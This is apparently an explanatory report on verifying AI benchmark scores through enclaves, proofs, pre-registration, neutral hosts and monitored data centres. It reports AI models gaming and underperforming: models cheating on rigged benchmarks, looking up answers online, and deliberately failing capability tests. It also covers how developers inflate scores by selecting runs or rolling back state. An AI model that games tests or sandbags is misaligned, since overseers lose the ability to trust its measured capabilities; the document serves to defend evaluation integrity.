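Another response is Schnabl and colleagues' suggestion of running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, which makes a forged score less likely but a leak more likely. For illustration, suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of three enclaves, and that the chances are independent. The chance of breaking all three is

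0.1³ = 0.1%,

but the chance of breaking at least one is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

The risk of an unnoticed false score has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, but the risk that the weights and questions leak has almost tripled. An evaluator with a public benchmark and an openly available model has no secrets to lose and can duplicate the run freely. For a closed model and private questions, it would be better to use one well-guarded machine, or to duplicate only questions the evaluator is willing to expose.

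The calculation also depends on the attacks being independent, which they aren't if one developer has all three machines. TEE.fail worked on Intel and AMD chips with the same kind of equipment, and it also undermined the GPU's attestation. Three brands of processor in one server room therefore protect much less than three machines with separate owners. The separate owners could use the same brand, although a flaw in that brand's software might then affect them all.

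If the scores disagree, the regulator knows that something is wrong but not which machine's score is correct. The parties also need to agree in advance on how to treat rounding differences between honest runs.

Multi-party computation could split the secrets among several operators so that none holds a full copy, but in Rajore and colleagues' test it was far slower than an enclave.

### Whose building is it?

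A start-up that rents its machines from an unrelated cloud provider can't attach a device to their memory. It would have to bribe the provider's staff, who would risk their jobs and their employer's reputation to help another company's benchmark score. The attestation is good evidence if the firmware is current, the revocation list is fresh and the cloud provider has signed a statement confirming that the start-up used its machines. Without that statement, the regulator can't be sure that the start-up used the cloud. The attestation is also weaker evidence if the provider has a large financial stake in the start-up.

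Developers with their own hardware could run evaluations in a neutral data centre, one that neither they nor the evaluator controls. The data centre would supply the server, endorse its chip and keep both parties' staff away from it. This gives the regulator roughly the same assurance as a rented cloud, and the regulator can inspect the server's cage more thoroughly than a cloud provider would normally allow. However, governments can compel a data centre to open the cage. That threatens the secrecy of weights and questions more than the accuracy of a company's score, but it would matter for verifying a treaty.

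When the machine is in the scored party's own server room, an attestation is weak evidence that the company itself hasn't cheated. It still protects against an employee who can log in to the server but can't physically open it, so it can assure the company's directors that one team hasn't inflated its own results. A regulator that suspects the whole company would need seals, cameras or an inspector in the room, and the company would then no longer have sole custody of the machine. Physical access to the machine doesn't help anyone forge a mathematical proof of the score.

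Google was both the scored party and the cloud operator when it tested Gemini on its own cloud. A signed statement that the machine was in Google's data centre, which would normally be reassuring, therefore confirms that the scored party had physical access to it. The Ethereum Research post argues that Google could also use software to tamper with a confidential virtual machine, either through its start-up firmware or through configuration tables that the host supplies and for which Google publishes no signed reference values.

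The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who argues that no cloud provider would order its staff to steal customers' data, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business. The same fear would discourage a provider from forging a score, though perhaps less strongly, since the order might involve only a handful of people and harm no cloud customer directly. The operator could avoid this risk by running the evaluation on a competitor's cloud, if it is willing to keep its encrypted weights in that competitor's building.

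## What can a valid attestation or proof leave out?

Suppose a neutral data centre hosts the enclave, nobody has extracted a key, and every signature and proof passes its check. The regulator then knows that a particular program, given particular files, produced the published score. It doesn't know how many other scores the developer discarded, or whether the score applies to the product customers use.

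### The best of 20 runs

A language model that chooses its words partly at random gets a slightly different score each time it takes a test. Suppose a test has 200 items and the model answers each one correctly with probability 0.7 on every run. Its average score is 70%, and the standard deviation of a single run is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A developer that runs the test 20 times and publishes the best result can therefore expect about 76%.

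| Number of runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 100 | 78% |

All 20 runs can have genuine attestations. The developer can publish one and delete the rest, and the published one will pass every check. Selection is even easier with a proof, because the developer can run the model 20 times and prove only the best run. In a test of dangerous capabilities, where the developer would prefer a low score, the lowest score from 20 runs averages about 64%.

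The gain from picking the best run is smaller if the model gets the same result on most items every time. A model that always answers 120 of 200 items correctly, always fails 40 and has an even chance on the other 40 still averages 70%, but its best of 20 runs is only about 73%.

Benchmark scores can vary more than the simple calculation suggests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one agent configuration on the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% with a mean of 69.4%, so publishing only the best run would have overstated the mean by 7.4 points. Some of the variation came from the grader, a language model that wrote new marking criteria for each run.

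The amount of variation also depends on the model. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), models solved the same programming contests three times and received Elo ratings. MiniMax-M2's ratings differed by up to 349 points, while Kimi K2's stayed within 29. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) shows that competing models' scores overlapped so much over 30 runs that a single run of each could reverse their ranking.

A developer can also try different prompts and settings until one gives a good score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares this to p-hacking, where a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. It cites Baumann and colleagues, who found that in studies that use language models to label data, a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing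 the model and prompt.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (now Arena) is a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let companies test several private versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't tell how much Meta or any other company gained.

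The researchers measured the effect with their own models. They submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Some of the researchers had previously entered models from Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticised.

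Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error of about 20 points either way. That is true, but publishing the higher of two noisy scores still inflates the result. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. New votes are a good remedy because the developer chose the model before anyone cast them.

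Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those for private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has done neither. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several anonymous versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during the test.

Arena has made smaller changes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 2025 Arena has marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. It had first proposed doing this only when more than ten models were tested in parallel. In July 2025 it also began giving less weight to comparisons between models that appear often. This widened the margins of error, so more models now tie.

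### Runs that the host switches off

Whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, and can therefore discard bad runs. If the harness displays its progress, the host can stop a run that is going badly after 100 questions and start again. If the final result reaches the developer first, the developer can block the message and repeat the run. The regulator never receives an attestation for the discarded runs.

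Other sciences deal with selective reporting through advance registration. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers commit to their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data. For an AI evaluation, the developer could register the hashes of the model and questions, the code measurement, all the settings, the number of runs, and how it will combine the results. If it commits to reporting the average of five runs of the 200-item test, it can't choose the best run, and the average has a standard deviation of only 1.4 points.

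The regulator also needs to know which runs started. It can issue a new nonce for each start and send the key to the questions only to an enclave whose attestation contains that nonce. Each start leaves an entry in a log the regulator keeps outside the host. If the developer starts 20 runs and submits one result, the log shows 19 runs without a result.

The enclave should encrypt its result for the regulator and show it to the developer only after the log has confirmed receipt. The developer can still use the host to block the encrypted result, but has to decide whether to do so before seeing the score.

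Runs can also crash by accident, so the registration has to specify how to treat an unfinished one. Counting the unanswered questions as wrong removes any incentive to stop a run, but it also penalizes a developer for a power cut. Allowing one restart is less harsh, but a developer that can see the score could then discard a first run below 70% and accept the second, which would raise its score by about 1.3 points on average.

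A log of started runs does not record practice runs outside the enclave. A developer that has the questions can try many random seeds on an ordinary computer, then start the enclave or generate the proof with the best one.

Both problems can be fixed by deriving the seed from the regulator's nonce, as Sable does, after the developer has registered the model. If the software also adds numbers in a fixed order, each registered run has only one possible score, so the developer gains nothing by repeating it. The developer could still try different models and prompts before registering, unless the questions are secret.

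### Going back to a saved state

A long evaluation usually saves its progress so that a crash doesn't waste days of work. The enclave can encrypt and authenticate the saved file before writing it to the host's disk, so the host can't alter it undetected. But the host can keep every version and later give the enclave an old one, which passes the enclave's checks because the enclave wrote it. The hardware's replay protection covers a running machine's memory but not files on disk.

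Such a rollback makes selection much more effective. Suppose the 200-item test saves its state after every 50 items, and the host can see the score for each block. The host runs each block five times and continues from the best attempt. Each block's score has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the expected score on the full test is about 77%. Five complete runs would take the same amount of computing, but the best of them would average only 74%. With 20 attempts at each block, the expected score rises to about 82%.

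Schnabl and colleagues count rollback among the attacks their audit system must withstand. Their published protocols omit replay prevention, though they say a real implementation would need it. Their enclaves have no permanent storage, so an attacker has no saved state to restore, but a crash would lose the whole run.

An evaluation that lasts for days needs a counter outside the host, because the host could restore an old copy of a counter on its own disk along with the enclave's saved state. Each time the enclave saves its state to a file, it sends the regulator a counter value and the file's hash. After a restart, it requests the latest value from the regulator, with a fresh nonce so that the host can't replay an old reply, and rejects any earlier file. Deriving the seed for each question from the nonce and the question's number also helps, because a repeated block then gives the same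 answers.

### Where the questions came from

An attestation can contain the hash of the question file, but the hash does not show who wrote the questions or how they chose them. A developer could collect 200 items that its model already answers correctly and call the file a medical safety test. For a published benchmark, the regulator can compare the hash with one that the publisher has signed. If the file is supposed to contain questions from real patients, the hospital that collected the questions has to sign it, and the regulator has to trust the hospital's account of how it selected them.

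The hash also doesn't show whether the model was trained on the questions. South and colleagues concede that a developer could fit a model to a benchmark, serve that same model to customers, and pass every check even though the model is bad. Benchmark questions often end up in training data even without dishonesty. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

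Training on material that resembles the test can also raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The change brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge and doesn't represent the leaderboard's human votes. The experiment still matters for fixed benchmarks, because a regulator that searched the training data for the exact test questions might find nothing wrong.

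The evaluator can prevent a model from training on the questions by writing them after the developer commits to the weights. For example, if the developer publishes a commitment to the weights on 1 March and the evaluator writes the questions in April, the regulator can rule out such training without seeing any training data. The evaluator can also give the model old and new questions of similar difficulty. A much lower score on the new ones would suggest that the model had learned the old ones.

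### A grader that asks someone else

Many graders send each answer to a language model on another company's servers. The enclave can check that company's certificate and encrypt the connection, so the host can't alter the reply. But the enclave's attestation covers only the code that sends the request and receives the reply. In the trial by Jin and colleagues, for example, the agent's software ran in the enclave while GPT-5.1 ran at OpenAI.

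If an outside company provides the judge model, it can change the model without changing its name, a problem that *Trusting the Tool* lists for closed models in general. If the scored party provides the judge, it controls part of the scoring. Even an honestly chosen judge can bias the result. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that model judges tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model family.

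*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged judge on the same answers moved the total by about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. This could be tolerable to a regulator interested in the total, but not to one that wants a list of the dangerous answers. Having the judge give only a label lowered the total by 4.09 points, so the registration should include the judge's instructions.

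The best remedy is to run the judge inside the enclave and include the hash of its weights in the attestation. This is easiest with a judge built for the purpose. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* mentions that MLCommons has replaced the group of judges that first graded AILuminate with a single deterministic grader it trained itself. If the judge has to stay outside, the harness should record every request and reply so the regulator can regrade a sample with a different judge.

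With a proof, the developer supplies the judge's replies to the circuit as inputs and could make them up. To prevent this, the judge's provider would have to sign each reply, and the circuit or the regulator would have to check the signatures.

The model under test may use the internet too. NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught some models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, reduced their performance by about 15%. An evaluator can prevent these lookups by giving the model a saved collection of web pages inside the enclave, which also keeps the pages the same between runs.

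### What a weight hash fixes

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well on Chatbot Arena, but the tested version was not the one Meta had released. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's explanation that Meta had customised the tested version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. The organisers then added the released version as a separate entry. If Meta had run the tested version in an enclave, the attestation would have been valid, and only comparing the tested model's hash with the released model's would have revealed the difference.

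A hash of the weights fixes every number in the model's file. It is both stricter and looser than a customer might expect:

| Change after the evaluation | Does the weight hash change? | Can the answers change? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes | Yes |
| Quantisation (fewer bits per number) | Yes | Yes, often slightly |
| Same numbers in a different file format | Yes | No |
| New system prompt | No | Yes |
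| Tools added or removed | No | Yes |
| Different settings for random word choice | No | Yes |
| Safety filter removed | No | Yes |

A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. If those instructions were to refuse every question about chemistry, the model could do very well on a test of chemical weapons risks. If the developer then removed them for customers, the weight hash would still match.

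Omissions from an attestation or proof are a realistic concern for leaderboards. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed a company to choose the system prompt for a test of a public model. The sentence allowing this is not in the current policy. For models on the leaderboard before their official release, Arena requires written confirmation that the released model will be identical. The confirmation is only a promise, but it gives Arena grounds to act, and Arena removes a model if it finds a difference.

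The developer should therefore commit to a complete list containing hashes of the weights, tokenizer, system prompt and filters, along with the tools and all the settings. An enclave that serves customers can attest to the same list. If the product differs, the customer can see which entry has changed and ask for evidence that the change doesn't matter. For instance, a developer that has quantised the model could compare the two versions' scores.

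An attestation stays valid indefinitely, even after the developer updates the evaluated product. A regulator can set an expiry date for scores and require a new evaluation whenever an entry on the list changes.

### A faithful run of a bad test

*Execution integrity* means that the agreed program ran on the agreed inputs. *Validity* means that the resulting score measures what its readers think it measures. Enclaves and proofs provide only execution integrity. South and colleagues write that an attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself."

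A grader can run exactly as written and still score agents incorrectly. Until October 2026, one of Arena's scores for agents measured how many turns an agent took to recover from a command-line error. Arena found that an agent that made no errors received no credit. The rules for detecting errors also sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure.

A correct answer may also be a coincidence. Huang and colleagues describe two models that calculate a patient's risk of stroke and both get the right score of 2. But one infers high blood pressure from a kidney test instead of reading the doctor's note, and skips one of the rules about age. A grader that compares only the final score passes both, although the one that made these errors would fail on a patient with slightly different test results.

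More capable models may exploit such weaknesses more often. NIST reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally did so more often. In another example, agents taking SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, found information about later versions of the software in the project's history.

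Evaluators can reduce these risks before a run by giving the grader wrong answers and deliberate cheats to see whether it accepts them. After the run, people should check a random sample of the graded answers. If they find a flaw, the evaluator should correct the grader, regrade every model and publish both sets of scores. If the grader could be replaced without disclosure, the developer or evaluator could keep correcting it until the score improved.

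### Models that underperform on purpose

A low score can be misleading as well. If a law restricts models that can help with cyberattacks, a developer benefits when its model fails the test for that ability. The developer could train the model to do badly on recognisable test questions, or the model might do so without the developer intending it. Schnabl and colleagues mention deliberate underperformance as a weakness of current audits, but their own system would also just record the low score accurately.

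Evaluators have to try to draw out a hidden ability, for example with different prompts or some additional training on similar tasks. A sharp improvement after very little training would suggest that the model already had the skill. Evaluators can also examine the model's internal activations while it answers. Training the model and examining its activations usually require access to the weights.

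An enclave could let an evaluator run approved code on a model's weights without seeing them. Trask and colleagues list several tests that need such access, including probes of a model's internal values, but in their trial with Gemini they only sent prompts and collected answers. Even with full access, failing to draw out a skill doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

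## When are enclaves and proofs unavailable, and what can replace them?

Each GPU enclave in the trials described so far used a single NVIDIA H100. As of late 2026, enclaves can hold much larger models, but only on some chips, and the best-known model services don't appear to offer enclaves through their ordinary interfaces. Some tests also depend on people, websites or laboratory equipment that neither an enclave nor a proof can cover.

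### What NVIDIA's GPUs can attest

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a compatibility list that includes software from 2026, covers single H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, as well as several H100s, H200s or B200s working together. Older statements that an attested run can use only one GPU are therefore out of date.

On H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine and attests all of them. An answer in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirms that this mode doesn't encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. The unencrypted traffic may give someone with physical access to the server another place to attack.

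The newer B200 and B300 servers encrypt this traffic for up to eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (July 2026). The cloud company Corvex (2026) announced in March that it was among the first to have such a B200 system in production.

NVIDIA measured the slowdown with an open model of 397 billion parameters on a B300 server. Turning on the protection reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The runs with and without the protection all used a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any slowdown from the virtual machine itself.

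A model needs about one gigabyte of GPU memory per billion parameters if each parameter is stored in 8 bits, and twice that at 16 bits. Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists 288 gigabytes of memory for a B300, and NVIDIA lists 20.7 terabytes for its new Vera Rubin rack. The table shows upper limits, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

| Hardware | GPU memory | Largest model at 8 bits | Largest model at 16 bits |
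|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 96 billion parameters | 48 billion |
| One B300 | 288 GB | 288 billion | 144 billion |
| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 2.3 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Vera Rubin rack, 72 GPUs | 20,700 GB | 20.7 trillion | 10.4 trillion |

The 8-billion-parameter model that Schnabl and colleagues ran on a CPU would fit on any of these. NVIDIA's 397-billion-parameter test model needs at least two B300s. Developers of leading closed models rarely publish how large those models are, but eight B300s can hold more than two trillion parameters at 8 bits. Lack of memory is therefore no longer an obvious reason to refuse an enclave.

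An evaluator should be more careful about planning around the rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single protected domain. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would begin to offer the hardware in the second half of the year. In June, the summary of an NVIDIA talk at the CC Summit (2026) still included attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system in its list of challenges.

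A platform can also be officially supported yet unsuitable for an evaluator who doesn't trust the server's owner. NVIDIA's list of compatible processors includes AMD's Milan generation, from which Shen and Qin extracted the secret that lets the owner forge reports.

### AMD, Google, Amazon and the desktop

Around the start of 2026, the blogger elsiejang1 surveyed public documentation and found on-chip enclaves only in NVIDIA's accelerators (*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*).

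AMD's SEV-TIO lets a confidential virtual machine check an attached device's identity and configuration before sharing private memory with it. SEV-TIO covers only the processor's side, and the accelerator must also prevent the host from accessing the data it receives. According to elsiejang1, AMD's Instinct accelerators have no enclave of their own, so the protection depends on the CPU's enclave and the link between the two chips.

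The evidence is mixed on whether Google's TPUs support confidential computing. A Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that they did not yet. In November, Google announced Private AI Compute, a cloud service for sensitive user data. Google says the service's TPU platform, from the sixth-generation chip onwards, has security properties "comparable to a typical TEE", runs only attested workloads and gives administrators no access to them. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the service relies on an AMD-based enclave.

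These statements are compatible if the protection comes mainly from the system around the TPU. But if Google attested its own model on TPUs, it would be vouching for itself even more than in the Gemini trial, because it also designs the chips.

elsiejang1 found no on-chip memory encryption comparable to NVIDIA's in Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. AWS can attest to the software on a machine before it decrypts a model's weights, but its Nitro Enclaves have historically covered only the CPU.

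These differences matter even when a developer has plenty of NVIDIA GPUs. Anthropic, for instance, runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA hardware. An attested evaluation on NVIDIA GPUs would not show whether customers served from the other chips get the same model with the same settings.

NVIDIA's compatibility list for confidential computing includes no gaming cards or laptops. Not all Blackwell hardware supports it either. According to the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with a Blackwell GPU, does not.

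### Calling a model through its usual interface

Most outside evaluators send prompts to a company's interface and receive answers, so they don't choose the hardware. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined documentation for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock as it stood on 22 May, and found that none of the four offered enclave-backed answers through its interface. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves as separate cloud products but had not connected them to these model services.

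The finding rests on one researcher's reading of public documents, so it would not cover a private arrangement or a product launched after May. Google arranged an enclave for the Gemini trial in August, which shows that a provider can offer more to a chosen evaluator than to an ordinary customer.

Despite this finding, some companies already sell or run attested models. Tinfoil does so commercially. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a much larger service, which runs on Google Cloud and uses NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Apple keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the service. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, it bases the attestation on at least two independent vendors. An evaluator could ask for the same precautions, although Apple designed them to protect privacy, not to verify scores.

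Ansari expects that regulators could require attested inference within two or three years. Ansari attributes its absence to providers' product decisions rather than missing technology. NVIDIA's performance figures support this explanation for models on its newer GPUs. A provider that spreads a model across several makers' chips would have more work to do.

### Tests that reach outside the computer

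If an agent has to research a question on the live internet, an enclave can record the pages it receives. But a proof of computation would have to take those pages as inputs, and a regulator couldn't repeat the test later if the pages had changed. The developer could also publish the answer on a website before the run. The enclave would accurately record the agent finding it, but someone would have to read the recorded pages to notice that the answer had been planted.

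Human judgement creates a similar gap. A grader can sign a verdict together with the hash of the answer, which prevents the host from changing either one. The signature doesn't show that the grader read the answer carefully or had no ties to the developer. An evaluator can have two people grade the same sample independently and publish how often they agree, but readers still have to trust how the evaluator chose the graders.

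Evaluations that involve robots or laboratory work are even harder to verify. If a robot has to sort 50 objects, the enclave can attest only to the camera images that reach it. A camera with its own signing key could prove that it took the images, but the signature would still be valid if the developer had played a recording on a screen in front of the lens. In a test of whether a model helps novices with a laboratory procedure, a trustworthy person has to prepare the samples, make sure that no expert steps in, and record the results. Cryptography can then protect that record from changes.

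A long agent run may involve dozens of machines. Each needs its own attestation, and the evaluator has to check every connection between them, because the host could otherwise insert an answer from an unattested machine. If a machine fails during the run, its replacement has to pass the same checks before it joins. It may be more practical to put only the model and the grader in enclaves, leave the other machines outside, and record everything that passes between the enclaves and those machines.

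Closed software, like the uninspected code in the Gemini trial, can run in an enclave, but nobody outside the company can match its hash to source code. The evaluator can still use the hash to confirm that two developers' models were graded by the same program. The company could also let an auditor read the source later and check that it produces that hash.

### Permission, people and money

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the model's owner, the machine's owner and the data's owner distrust one another. In an evaluation, each owner may want its own lawyers and engineers to approve the arrangement.

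NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* illustrates the technical approvals. It divides responsibility among several parties, including a model provider, a platform operator and the party that releases the keys. They have to agree on the operating system, driver and software image, and register the image's hash before the model's decryption key is released. Even a routine update can require another round of checks.

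NVIDIA also requires every GPU on a server to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. To lend an evaluator even one GPU from a busy eight-GPU server, a developer therefore has to take the whole server out of normal service for the length of the test. At least for models on newer GPUs, the lost server time and the staff time are likely to cost more than the loss of a few percent in speed.

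A developer may also decline. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that UK AISI tests models before release by agreement with developers and has no legal mandate for this testing. Without the developer's consent, an evaluator can often test a public model through its ordinary interface but can't access an unreleased one. A buyer or regulator has more influence if it makes independent testing a condition of purchase or approval. Otherwise it receives the developer's own report, which in Ansari's classification is neither independent nor a cryptographic attestation.

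### Moving the test, or part of it

An evaluator that can't get an enclave or a proof can take some of the work away from the scored party. Each way of doing this replaces trust in that party with trust in someone or something else.

| Arrangement | What the reader has to trust | What a dishonest developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer submits answers and evaluator grades them | The evaluator's grading | Get the answers from another model or a person |
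| Evaluator runs the model and the grader | The evaluator | Supply a different model from the one it sells |
| Neutral party runs both | The neutral party | Supply a different model from the one it sells |
| Inspector watches a run at the developer's site | The inspector and the developer's machine | Hide changes in the machine's software or firmware |
| Parties record network traffic and recompute a sample | The guards, the wiring and the reader's own side's computers | Use machines outside the guarded area |

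The easiest substitute to organise is for the evaluator to publish the questions and withhold the reference answers, or *labels*. The developer runs its model on its own machine and sends the model's answers to the evaluator, which grades them. The developer can't edit the labels or the grader because it never has them.

The developer can still learn the labels if it may submit as often as it likes. Suppose it has answered A to a multiple-choice question with options A to D, and it resubmits with the answer changed to B. If its total rises by one, B is right. If the total falls, A was right. If the total stays the same, the answer is C or D, and one more submission shows which, so no question needs more than two extra submissions. The evaluator can limit the number of submissions, or show scores on half of the questions during the contest and use the other half for the final ranking.

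If the evaluator runs the model itself, it knows which weights produced the answers, and it can disconnect the machine from the internet to keep its questions secret. For an open model, this is usually the simplest solution. The developer of a closed model has to trust the evaluator not to copy the weights.

An evaluator could use an enclave to host a closed model on its own machine without seeing the weights. NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI already use its GPUs to protect proprietary weights on business customers' premises, and IT-Online describes a similar offer for Google's Gemini models. A physical attack on the enclave would threaten the developer's secrets but not the score, because the evaluator owns the machine and wants an honest result.

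A neutral laboratory can hold both sides' secrets, but readers of the results have to trust its independence. A laboratory that the developer chooses and pays may want to please the developer. A regulator could reduce that incentive by assigning the laboratory and setting the fee.

When the model can't leave the developer's building, an inspector can go there. The inspector can pick one of several identical servers on the day, start it from a disk the evaluator prepared, unplug the network and keep the staff away until the run ends. A developer that wanted to cheat would have to tamper with all the servers in advance. But the inspector can't see what the firmware does underneath the evaluator's software.

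### MIRI's recorded traffic

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to check a data centre's work without requiring both sides to trust the same chips. The design is for agreements between rival states, each of which may suspect the other of tampering with a chip or pressuring its maker. Nobody has yet built the whole system.

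If a regulator and a developer used it for the 1,000-question benchmark, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The regulator installs network taps on the links into and out of the servers that run the model. Each tap hashes all the traffic, including the questions and answers.
2. The taps send out only the hashes. A fibre splitter gives the developer an identical copy of that output, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left.
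3. The developer stores the traffic itself and lists which hashes belong to which answers.
4. After the run, the regulator selects hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching traffic, and whatever is necessary to repeat the computation, into isolated computers in its own building.
5. These computers form at least three separate sets, one each for the developer, the regulator and a third party. Each set reruns the model on the selected questions, and a result leaves the room only if they all agree.

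The regulator can rely on the result because its own computers confirmed it. The developer can see that its secrets are safe by watching every outgoing signal. The only components both sides have to trust are simple ones without logic, such as splitters made of fused glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope.

The rerun needs fast GPUs, and the regulator may not trust those either. In Cankaya's solution, a small, trusted device gives the GPU the question but withholds the answer the developer recorded. The device then compares the GPU's answer with the recorded one itself. A doctored GPU can't copy an answer it never receives, so it has to do the computation to pass.

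Sampling keeps the work manageable in a large data centre. If 1% of the answers are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one, however many answers there are. A benchmark of 1,000 questions is small enough to recheck completely.

The taps would also expose discarded runs on the monitored servers, because every run leaves hashes that the regulator can ask the developer to explain. They would not detect runs on other computers.

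To reproduce an answer exactly, the parties need to know the type of GPU, the software versions, how the developer divided the model among the GPUs, and how many requests the server processed together. Only the number of requests changes during normal operation, and the developer can log it.

The system depends heavily on physical security. A hidden cable would bypass the taps, and a determined developer might send signals by radio or along the power lines, so guards and sensors have to watch the site continuously. Cankaya doesn't expect to block all hidden signals, but aims to reduce their capacity to less than a kilobit per second. One important component, a hard-wired device that would remove hidden messages from network traffic, doesn't exist yet.

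When a rerun doesn't match, the cause may be fraud or a hardware fault. The two sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate, or a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but these are goals, not measurements. Guards and three sets of computers would be excessive for checking one company's benchmark score. They make more sense where a government already needs to monitor a whole data centre and can use the same equipment to check evaluations.

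### A contestant with a gaming GPU

Suppose a contest offers a prize for the best small model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. One contestant has trained a model that runs on a gaming GPU at home and wants to keep its weights secret. The model answers 620 questions correctly.

The contestant's GPU can't attest the run. A proof would have to hide the weights, which Sable doesn't do, and FlashProve's published figures are for an H100, so they may not hold for the contestant's GPU. The organiser therefore sends out the questions without the labels and grades the answers the contestant sends back.

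The contestant can't interfere with the grader, but can paste the questions into a commercial chatbot that gets 820 right. The organiser's count of 820 is then accurate, but the file contains only 1,000 letters, so the organiser can't tell from it whether the contestant's own model chose them. A signature on the file would identify the contestant, not the model. A short deadline might prevent a group of friends from looking up the answers, but a chatbot could finish in time.

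The organiser needs evidence that the model produced the answers only if the prize is for the model, not for correct answers by any method. To provide it, the contestant can publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights before the questions come out. After grading, the organiser picks 20 questions at random, and the contestant reruns them with the committed weights on a neutral computer without internet access.

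The contestant's own model gets at least 200 fewer questions right than the submitted file, so at least 200 of the 1,000 answers must differ. The chance that 20 random picks miss all of them is about

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%.

Rounding differences may also cause occasional mismatches for an honest contestant. The organiser should measure how often this happens on practice questions before deciding how many mismatches to allow. With a small model and one-letter answers, it would be easier to run all 1,000 questions on the neutral computer and use the result as the official score.

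This doesn't work if the closed model belongs to a commercial service and the contestant has only written prompts for it. The contestant has no weights to bring, and the service is unlikely to attest its answers. The organiser can instead run the contestant's prompts through its own account with the service. It then knows that the answers came from the service, but has to trust the service about which model produced them.
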